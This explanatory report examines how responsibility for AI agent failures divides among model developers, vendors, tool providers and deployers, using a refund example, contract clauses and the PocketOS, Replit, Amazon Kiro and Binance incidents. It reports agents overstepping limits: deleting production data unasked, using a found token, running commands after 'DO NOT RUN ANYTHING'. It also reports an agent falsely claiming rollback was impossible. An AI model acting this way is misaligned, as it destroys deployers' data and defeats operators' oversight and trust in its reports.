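# Who Bears Responsibility When AI Agents Fail: Model Developers, Tool Providers, Deployers and Operators

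## Who is involved when an AI agent acts, and what it means to be responsible

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answer, an agent can send an email, change a file or move money itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure with a warning about hype.

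When an agent makes a costly mistake, several companies are usually involved. The model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying model. The agent vendor sells the software built around the model, as Cursor does for programmers. Tool providers run the services that the agent acts through, such as a cloud host, a bank or a shop. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. The operator is the person or team, often on the deployer's staff, that configures, instructs and supervises the agent. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the firm they want to hold responsible.

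One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent and builds the software around it. HubSpot, which sells business software, instead builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to customers. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

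The names of the roles vary, which causes confusion. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for a particular use, and "user" for the business that ultimately uses it. In the European Union's AI Act, that business is the "deployer" and the developer is the "provider".

### One refund, step by step

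Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A manager has instructed it to refund items that arrive broken, up to £50 each. A customer who spent £400 writes that one lamp, worth £40, arrived broken.

The shop is the deployer and the manager is the operator. Together they choose the task, the limit and the records the agent may read. They know the business better than anyone else in the chain, but they cannot inspect the model and may not have written all of its instructions. HubSpot's customers, for example, fill in fields in a template that HubSpot supplies.

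The agent software then sends the model the manager's instruction, the customer's message and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model returns text in a fixed format that names the refund tool and gives the details to use. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Software run by Anthropic's customer carries out the action, except for certain tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The model receives a tool's description and the result of using it, but never its code. So if the vendor's description doesn't mention that the refund tool returns the whole order unless the request names an amount, the model may send only the order number, and the shopper would then get £400 back for a £40 lamp.

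The model developer controls the training that shaped this output, but it knows nothing about the shop beyond the text in the request. It also cannot fully predict how its model will behave once in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often tell a test from real use.

How much the developer can see afterwards depends on the customer's arrangement. Under the standard rule in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. Other customers have zero data retention, which, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, means the company stores nothing after sending the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Since June 2026, those customers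 have had to accept 30 days of storage for the most capable models, although no employee can read the stored conversations by default, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A shop that complains three months later may have to rely on its own logs, or the vendor's, to establish what the model produced.

Before any money moves, the agent software can still reject the model's request or hold it for a person to review. A few lines of code that blocked any refund above £50, or any refund without an amount, would have caught this error.

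If the software goes ahead, it sends the request to a payment company with a credential, usually an API key, which works like a password between programs. Stripe's *API keys*, a guide from one such company, distinguishes secret keys, which give unrestricted access to an account, from restricted keys, which allow only the actions the account holder selects. The shop decides which kind to hand over. A restricted key might prevent the agent from changing the shop's bank details, but an agent that makes refunds needs a key that permits them.

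The payment company, which is the tool provider, receives a valid key and a request to reverse a payment. It does not ordinarily receive the customer's complaint or the manager's rule, so it cannot tell a deserved refund from a mistaken one. Stripe (2026) tells customers that it uses the key to verify "that a request is coming from you", so as far as the payment company can tell, the shop asked for the refund.

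Other services have even less information about who is calling. Of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven had stable, published identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets the receiving site confirm where they came from.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes much the same loop and points out that the receiver at each step can decline. The model need not answer the prompt, the agent software need not act on the answer, and the outside service need not grant access. Burgess concludes that ultimate responsibility lies with the agent's owner, who accepted everything the suppliers offered. On this view, the owner would be responsible for the missing £360.

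Reed and colleagues doubt that one party can bear all the responsibility. A supplier may keep what it knows about a risk confidential, or may not realise that it has created one. Some risks arise only when two companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would still hold the business that uses the agent mainly responsible, but would also assign responsibility to others according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

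The disagreement is about whether the power to refuse is enough to make someone responsible. Burgess has a good case with the lamp, because the shop could have insisted on a limit in code without understanding anything about the model. The argument is much weaker when the model has a flaw that only its developer could have found, since the shop would not have known what to refuse.

### Blame, contract, law and the final bill

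"Responsible" can mean at least four things, and different companies are often responsible in different senses. Suppose the shop's agent repeats its mistake all night and gives away £40,000, some of which belonged to independent sellers who trade through the shop.

Public blame depends on who tells the story and which names people recognise. The public can blame several companies at once, as it did after an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. It can also blame an individual. Burgess describes an "instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat" when a decision cannot be clearly traced to any person. A company can lose customers because of public blame, but blame alone does not oblige anyone to pay.

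Contractual risk is the share of any loss that each company agreed in advance to bear. If the vendor's contract limits claims to a year's fees, and the shop pays £6,000 a year, the shop bears at least £34,000 of the loss even if everyone accepts that the vendor's software caused it.

Legal liability is what a court would order. A seller who lost £900 never agreed to the vendor's limit, and the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit makes the general point that contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers or regulators. The seller might still lose against the vendor. Without a contract, the seller would probably have to prove carelessness, and English and American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss. The seller may have a better claim against the shop, under their contract.

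The party that ultimately bears the loss can be different again. An insurer may reimburse the shop, or some customers may return the money. If the vendor is insolvent, a judgment against it may be worth nothing. Who ultimately bears the loss matters a great deal for safety spending because, in the standard economic model of care, a party takes precautions according to the losses it expects to bear.

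Contracts and courts rely on a small vocabulary to sort all this out:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise in a contract that a product or service will meet a stated standard | The vendor promises that its agent will stop at any refund limit the shop sets. |
| Disclaimer | A statement that a party makes no such promise or accepts no responsibility | The model developer states that it does not guarantee accurate output. |
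| Liability cap | A contract term limiting what one party can recover from the other | The shop loses £40,000 and can recover only £6,000. |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders | A seller sues the shop, and the vendor pays the shop's damages and legal costs. |
| Negligence | Liability for harm that results from failing to take reasonable care, where the law imposes a duty to take it | The vendor skips basic tests, and its agent disables a safety alarm, injuring a worker. |
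| Product liability | Liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product | A heating agent overheats a boiler, and an injured tenant sues the maker. |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless | The tenant must prove the defect but need not prove carelessness. |
| Vicarious liability | Liability for a wrong that someone else committed, typically an employee | The manager carelessly removes the refund limit, and the shop answers for it. |
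| Joint and several liability | Liability of each responsible party for the whole loss | The shop and the vendor are both liable for £900, and the seller collects it all from the shop. |
| Recourse | A right to recover from another party after paying | The shop pays the seller £900 and reclaims the vendor's share. |

Several of these ideas do not fit AI agents well. Vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong, and an AI system is not a person in law. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* identifies this lack of legal personality as the starting premise of the taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. The shop can therefore be vicariously liable for its manager's careless use of the agent, but not for the agent's actions as if the agent were an employee.

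Negligence raises a different problem, because it depends on what a careful person could have foreseen, and agents do unexpected things. In its final statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". On a natural reading, "of the kind" means it is enough to foresee that a refund agent will sometimes refund too much, without predicting the £400 lamp. The statement does not bind courts, and it leaves open how a developer and a deployer would divide the loss.

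What counts as reasonable care will also change. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may look reasonable today but could look negligent once better practices are established.

### Alignment and containment

There are two broad ways to prevent the bad refund. Model-level alignment aims to make the model itself act as intended and stay within its instructions. External containment adds safeguards outside the model, such as narrow permissions, approval steps, isolation, monitoring and backups.

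The manager's £50 limit shows the difference. As an instruction to the agent, the limit works only if the model follows it, whereas a check on every refund in the agent software enforces it whatever the model produces, provided the check is sound. The instruction still relies on the model, even though the shop writes it, which can make it look like containment. Singapore's guidance for companies using agents makes a similar distinction, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a contrast between structural, rule-based controls and "model-based or prompt-layer" ones.

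The model developer mostly controls alignment. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing to ask rather than assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. These self-reported figures do not show that Claude pauses at the right moments. Vendors and deployers generally cannot retrain a closed model from scratch, but they can test models, write clearer instructions or switch supplier. Nine of the 30 agents in the *Index* explicitly let customers choose among different companies' models.

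Every party can help contain an agent. The vendor can build in approval steps and isolate the agent from other systems. The deployer can grant fewer permissions, keep backups and have staff review what the agent does. A tool provider can help even though it sees little of the reason for a request. Stripe lets customers tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and a designated reviewer must then approve sensitive actions before they take effect. The default rules cover refunds, but they apply automatically only if the customer tags the key. Model developers also help contain agents when they sell their own. Anthropic's apps, for example, let users allow an action, block it or require approval each time.

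In practice, vendors leave much of the work of securing agents to their customers. Staufer and colleagues found documented isolation for only nine of the 30 agents they examined. Of the 13 built for business workflows, seven had options for setting up guardrails but no documented isolation. Public documents may understate what companies do internally, but customers have to rely on them when choosing a product.

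Approval steps can fail because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes ignore repeated prompts, and has added a mode to its coding agent that asks for approval of a whole plan instead. Singapore's guidance suggests monitoring how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. This could reveal, for example, a reviewer who approves 300 refunds in ten minutes and so does little to limit harm from the agent's mistakes.

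Anthropic also argues that a well-trained model remains vulnerable if the software around it is badly configured or its tools are too permissive. A model developer has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the lamp example supports it. Improving a model can protect far more businesses than securing a single agent, because a few model families underlie so many agents that one developer's work can protect thousands of businesses. A shop that narrows its agent's permissions protects mainly itself and its customers, but it can do so the same day, without knowing how the model works.

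## Whom companies blame after an agent fails

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took about nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the database. Over the following week, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway's chief executive blamed the customer's AI; and many people online blamed Crane.

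### The deletion, link by link

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the software where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It met a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details did not work, and chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic could have prevented the loss with a model that stops and asks when it meets an obstacle. Anysphere had relied on written instructions in the standing text that Cursor sends to the model, and PocketOS had relied on rules for its own project, but neither set prevented the deletion.

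The agent needed a key to delete the volume, so it searched and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. PocketOS could have kept it where the agent could not read it, as Crane later conceded in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Cursor could also have confined the agent to the files it needed.

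The token could do far more than manage domains. Crane complains that on Railway "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Both are partly right. Customers could limit where a token worked, but The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, went through Railway's steps for creating one and found that even the narrowest kind permits any action within a single environment, such as staging or production. A staging token could not have touched live data, but a token for changing a live service's domains has to work in production, where it could also delete the database. PocketOS could have picked a narrower token, and Railway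 could have offered one that managed only domains. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens led people towards more access than they needed.

The agent then sent the deletion request by running a command on the computer, and Cursor could have held that command until a person approved it. Crane says Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation that can block commands liable to change or wipe out live systems. The Daily WTF infers that PocketOS had switched approvals off, which would move much of the fault to PocketOS, but Crane's account does not mention the setting.

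Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas anyone deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane thinks an API should require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a reply to a text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because cloud hosts generally treat a valid key as proof of intent, much as the payment company did with the £400 lamp refund. A delay avoids that disagreement because Railway would not have had to work out who sent the request or why, and it had already built one into its website.

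Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway's documentation had warned. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. A recent backup held with another company would have prevented most of the disruption that followed. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups off site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

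The model made two bad choices in this chain when it deleted a volume and used a key it had found by chance. The other failures were in containment. A key that could only manage domains would have saved the data however badly the model behaved, and so would a 48-hour delay. A person reading the command before it ran would probably have saved it too.

### The case against each company

Crane mainly faults Cursor for failing to provide the protection it promised. PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, written safety rules and chosen a tool that advertised protection against destructive commands. He also lists earlier failures. In one, an agent kept running commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING," and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged the bug in December 2025. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer who keeps live data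 there. He adds that Railway promoted a service for connecting agents the day before the deletion.

Critics said that Crane was blaming everyone but himself. He replied that a driver is not at fault when the airbags he paid for turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor's guardrails, if Cursor did promise to stop a command like this one, but it fits the backups less well because Railway disclosed in its documentation that deleting a volume would delete them.

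Crane says much less about the model. He left the question of "model-level responsibility versus integration-level responsibility" to a later post, and most of his demands are for containment: confirmation steps, narrower tokens, separate backups and published recovery times. He argues that a vendor's instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real barriers belong in the services an agent acts through. This is sound engineering but awkward for Crane, because PocketOS's own safety rules were also instructions to a model.

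Many people blamed PocketOS. One widely shared reply on X called the post a "scathing indictment of AI and also 100% this guy's fault". Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, thought this harsh but "not entirely wrong". Boran argues that Crane was vibe coding, or accepting an AI's work without reviewing it, while the agent had broad access to live systems. The column offers no evidence of how closely anyone at PocketOS was watching the agent.

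The Daily WTF argues more fully that PocketOS shares the blame, because it left a powerful key unsecured, used one company for both hosting and backups, and did not read the documentation for either. Crane's list of Cursor's past disasters also counts against him, since anyone who knew of them had reason to supervise the agent closely. Some of this argument is guesswork. The article assumes that PocketOS kept the key in its shared code, but Abdelwahab says it was on a user's machine, which is careless but more common. The article does not excuse the vendors, and argues that a disaster like this is never one party's fault.

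Other critics thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This does not help him much, because an agent that can read a computer's files has access to any keys in them, whether or not anybody intended it.

*Agents of Chaos*, a preprint of February 2026, provides better evidence that the problem was not peculiar to PocketOS. Researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford tested agents with access to file systems, email and other online accounts. Information Age reports that some of the agents carried out "destructive system-level actions", while others disclosed sensitive information, consumed computing resources without control or spread unsafe practices to other agents. In some cases this led to a partial takeover of the system. If agents behave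 this way in researchers' tests, one founder's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. But the preprint came out two months before the deletion, which supports the critics who say that Crane had fair warning.

Railway's explanation changed within days. Cooper first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". By Wednesday he was telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the usual delay. The word "customer" implies that the agent was PocketOS's responsibility. "Legacy" makes the API sound forgotten, although Abdelwahab describes the same behaviour as one that customers' automated systems had always relied on. In his more candid post, Abdelwahab admits that the confusing tokens and the missing delay were Railway's to fix. Railway added the delay that week.

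Cursor and Anthropic stayed out of the argument over blame. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* noted after the recovery that neither seemed to have addressed its part in the deletion. Cursor's silence matters more for understanding what happened, because the company was well placed to explain why its guardrails let the command through.

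Crane and Railway also disagreed about the safety of a service Railway had been promoting, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Crane argued that Railway had built the service on the same permissions that had just allowed his data to be destroyed. Abdelwahab answered that the service keeps no long-lived tokens on disk, lets users choose which projects an agent can reach, and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

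The command that Crane published went straight to Railway's API and never touched the MCP service, so the protocol did not cause the deletion. The Daily WTF points out that Cursor asks for approval of MCP actions by default, but this command was not an MCP action, so that default does not show what Cursor should have done with it. Abdelwahab's assurance still goes too far, because a fixed set of tools prevents an agent from inventing new operations but not from choosing the wrong one.

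### Why the "confession" explains so little

The press gave most attention to the long apology the agent produced when Crane asked it to explain the deletion. According to the apology, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether production used the same volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also included the line "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents the apology as "the agent on the record, in writing".

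A model writes an answer like this as it writes everything else, by continuing the text it has been given. By then the text included the safety rules, the command, and a question that assumed the agent was guilty. The Daily WTF points out that the model could list the broken rules simply because they were in that text, and suggests that the right question could get it to confess to something it hadn't done. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will appease the user. If Crane had asked why the deletion was a sensible step, the model might well have defended it.

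One rule in the apology forbids destructive "git commands", which act on a project's version history, but deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The apology applies the rule anyway, on the grounds that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push", one of the git commands that the rule forbids. Most people would agree with the spirit of that, but the argument was made afterwards and doesn't show how the model treated the rule at the time.

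The claim about staging matters most for assigning blame. If the model mistook a live volume for a test one, clearer labels on Railway's side might have prevented the deletion. If it never took the difference into account, the fault lies more with the model's lack of caution, and so with Anthropic. Only the apology supports the claim that it confused the two. Futurism warned that Crane's account was "not wholly reliable" because it leaned so heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. A log of the files the agent opened, together with what the model wrote before sending the command, would be much better evidence.

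### Replit, Amazon and Binance

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service that builds and hosts software using its own AI agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing was supposed to change. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but the rollback did work and Lemkin got the data back, according to Fortune (2025). SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination".

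Replit took the blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Masad could instead have asked why a customer was letting an experimental agent near live data. Others more or less did, including The Stack, whose headline described a "vibe coding CEO" deleting the database.

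Amazon took the opposite position in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

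Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the event had affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon denied that a second outage in the newspaper's report had affected AWS.

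Both accounts of the December outage can be true. A badly configured role would have given Kiro permission to delete the environment, but Kiro would still have had to choose to delete it, and Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro did so. Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the AI's involvement a "coincidence", and responds that a person could have made the same error but in this case did not. The permission was worth fixing, and Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, but that does not show that the agent's choice was reasonable.

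The Binance theft of October 2026 differs from the other cases because it was a crime. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation. In June an employee who wanted a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September they lured another engineer into a sham job interview with an assignment that contained hidden code. In October they used that engineer's computer to access one of Binance's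 internal AI tools.

Landymore's headline does not match these facts. The employee who wanted to vibe code was the victim of a fake advertisement, and no AI-written code let the thieves in. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, blamed AI more generally. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the excessive permissions were all familiar methods, and that "None of it required a model". The only new step was that the attackers used the victim's own AI tool to reach two more engineers' computers. Segal sells software that detects suspicious video calls, so he has an interest in how companies interpret the attack,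 but his explanation fits the published sequence of events better than Zhao's.

The companies that explained these incidents stood in very different positions:

| Incident | Who supplied the AI tool | Whose systems it acted on | Who put it to work | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Anysphere, using Anthropic's model | Railway | PocketOS | Railway blamed the customer's agent and token, and partly its own API |
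| Replit | Replit | Replit | Jason Lemkin | Replit blamed itself |
| Kiro | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon blamed a user's configuration |
| Binance | Binance | Binance | Binance, then its attackers | Binance described a long deception of its staff |

Replit had sold Lemkin both the agent and the hosting, so the only outsiders it could have blamed were Lemkin himself and whoever made the underlying model. Railway could blame a customer's agent. Amazon filled every role, so it had to blame either its product or its staff. It also sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason to prefer "user error". Four incidents cannot prove a pattern, but in each one the company gave an explanation that its business could withstand.

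### The moral crumple zone

What happened at Amazon may be an example of what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed that an open valve was shut. The light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

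The idea applies when a person had little control and blaming that person shields somebody who had more. Amazon's outage is the most likely match. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from rival tools, which apparently annoyed them. "User error" would be a fair description if the engineer had personally granted the excessive permissions, but a poor one if the engineer used the recommended agent with a role that someone else had configured. Amazon has not said who set up the role. Its new rule on second reviews suggests that the old process, for which the company was responsible, allowed one person's mistake to reach live systems.

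Crane fits the theory less well. He controlled the key and the backups, so blaming him for those is not scapegoating. But he had no control over the missing delay in Railway's API, and people who called the deletion entirely his fault were excusing Railway for its part. Unlike most operators, he could also defend himself publicly, in a post that drew more than six million views. Replit did the opposite of what the theory predicts, because it took blame that could have fallen on its customer.

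At Binance, a headline shifted the blame onto employees, and Segal describes how such blame can also discourage employees from reporting attacks. An engineer who suspects that a job interview was a trap has to admit to job hunting, perhaps on a company laptop, to report it. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, since otherwise they will hear about attacks late.

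Cooper blamed the machine when he spoke of a "rogue customer AI", and Elish's theory does not cover this. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called this kind of blame a "convenient framing" when discussing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Khlaaf argued that talk of autonomous models let OpenAI escape responsibility for skipping basic precautions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar view from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson claimed that when companies have said a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told.

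Brinsa points out that PocketOS is a harder case. Calling its agent "rogue" is accurate in that it broke the written rules, but misleading about its permissions, because it used only access that people had granted.

### What incident databases record

Counting entries in public databases of AI failures would not show which companies cause the most harm, as the PocketOS entries illustrate. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of a system that PocketOS and Crane deployed. The entry has no field for a tool provider, so Railway's API appears only in a list of "implicated" systems. A separate classification, which the page labels as machine-generated, gives "AI" as the main cause.

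The entry rests on three press reports, but they provide limited corroboration because the press coverage drew mainly on Crane's post. One of them, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, a distinction the incident database's categories cannot record.

Automated records also contain mistakes. The monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, uses AI to write entries from news coverage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* files the car rental software under "Real estate" and omits the recovery of the data. It also describes a "30-hour outage", apparently from Crane's "30-hour timeline", which was the time between the deletion and his post. News reports contain mistakes too. Leib's article for ABC News calls Cursor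 "Railway's AI code editor", so a database compiled from that sentence would assign the agent to the wrong company. The article also wrongly dates the deletion to Saturday 25 April, the day of Crane's post.

Even if every entry were accurate, the databases would be a poor sample of agent failures. PocketOS is in them because its founder wrote a furious post that went viral, and the December outage at Amazon became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper. If a company quietly restores its data and settles with its supplier, there is no press report to collect. The databases also don't record how many agents ran without trouble. Most agents run on a few model families, so the developers of those models would appear in many entries even if their models were safer than the rest.

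The entries also list the parties without any assessment of what each one did. A count of incidents by alleged developer would include Incident 1469 for Anthropic and Anysphere but not for Railway, the only one of the three to admit a fault that week.

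## What model developers and agent vendors accept in their contracts

Any claim for PocketOS's losses would have started with its suppliers' contracts. A deployer such as PocketOS has a contract with the agent vendor, and the vendor has a separate one with the model developer, whose terms call the vendor the "Customer". The deployer has no contract with the model developer unless it also buys from the developer directly.

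Cursor's agent and the Grok models have come under one owner since the deletion. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product is now called Grok Build but keeps the same software around the model. Customers still sign their contracts with Anysphere.

### Three business contracts, clause by clause

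The table gives the clauses of the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which covers its sales to businesses. The latest version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that the latest version keeps the same liability cap, and a version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, keeps most of the other clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. The table gives Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* as it stood on 4 December 2026.

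| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer bears all risks of code that runs without review |
| Reliance on outputs | Customer must judge whether output suits its use and where a person should review it | Customer is solely responsible for using output and judging its accuracy | Customer must evaluate all risks of using suggestions |
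| Warranty | None on performance; otherwise "as is" | Service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | Service will perform substantially as documented; otherwise "as is" |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, customer's breach of the use restrictions |
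| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect losses, and any loss of data, revenue or profits |
| Company covers customer against | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer covers company against | Claims about its inputs and data, or prohibited uses | Claims about misuse, its content, or any application it builds on the service | Claims about its data, or use that breaches the agreement |

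Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that Microsoft's terms similarly make users responsible for how they use the output of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and do not guarantee that the output is accurate or suitable for making decisions.

OpenAI deals with agents most directly in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, which override the main agreement where the two conflict. The terms tell customers who use OpenAI's agent features, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share". Customers must set suitable limits, review what the agent does and watch any account it can spend from. They must also promptly raise any payment errors with the bank or payment provider.

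The main text of Anthropic's business terms has no clause about agents' actions, but its general rules cover them. The customer is responsible for everything done under its account and for deciding where a person should review output before using it. A person can take their time reviewing a chatbot's output, but with an agent, as Barry puts it, "the output is the action", so reviewing the output afterwards can't prevent the action.

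Cursor's contract is the most specific about software that acts alone. A customer who turns on automatic execution, which lets the agent run code without anyone reviewing it, assumes "all risks", including data loss. With the feature off, the customer approves each command and is still responsible for evaluating the risks of what it approves.

If a customer keeps the safeguards on and the software runs the command anyway, the customer might have a claim, because Cursor warrants that its service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. Crane said the documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, so a business customer in his position could argue that Cursor broke its warranty. PocketOS may not have had that argument, because Cursor disclaims every warranty in the *Terms of Service* that cover customers without a business agreement. ConductAtlas dates those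 terms to 13 January 2026.

Clifford Chance, an international law firm, also warns in its briefing *Agentic AI* (2026) that customers often carry the risk of what agents do, and that liability "may still fall entirely on them" even when they configured the agent correctly. The firm gives no count of contracts, so "often" rests on its lawyers' experience. The lamp refund shows how this can happen. A gap in the vendor's description of the refund tool could cause the agent to fail even if the shop's instruction was flawless, and under "as is" terms the shop would have no promise to enforce.

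Vendors also pass disclaimers on to their own customers. Anthropic requires businesses to warn their users to check factual statements in its models' output before relying on them. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, contain an almost identical clause. Cursor added its own warning ten months before the PocketOS deletion. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that the new wording listed the weaknesses of AI models and made users bear all the risks of using the models' suggestions.

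### What consumers get

Individuals who use agents get even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is reasonable advice for a draft email, but it does not help once an agent has deleted files.

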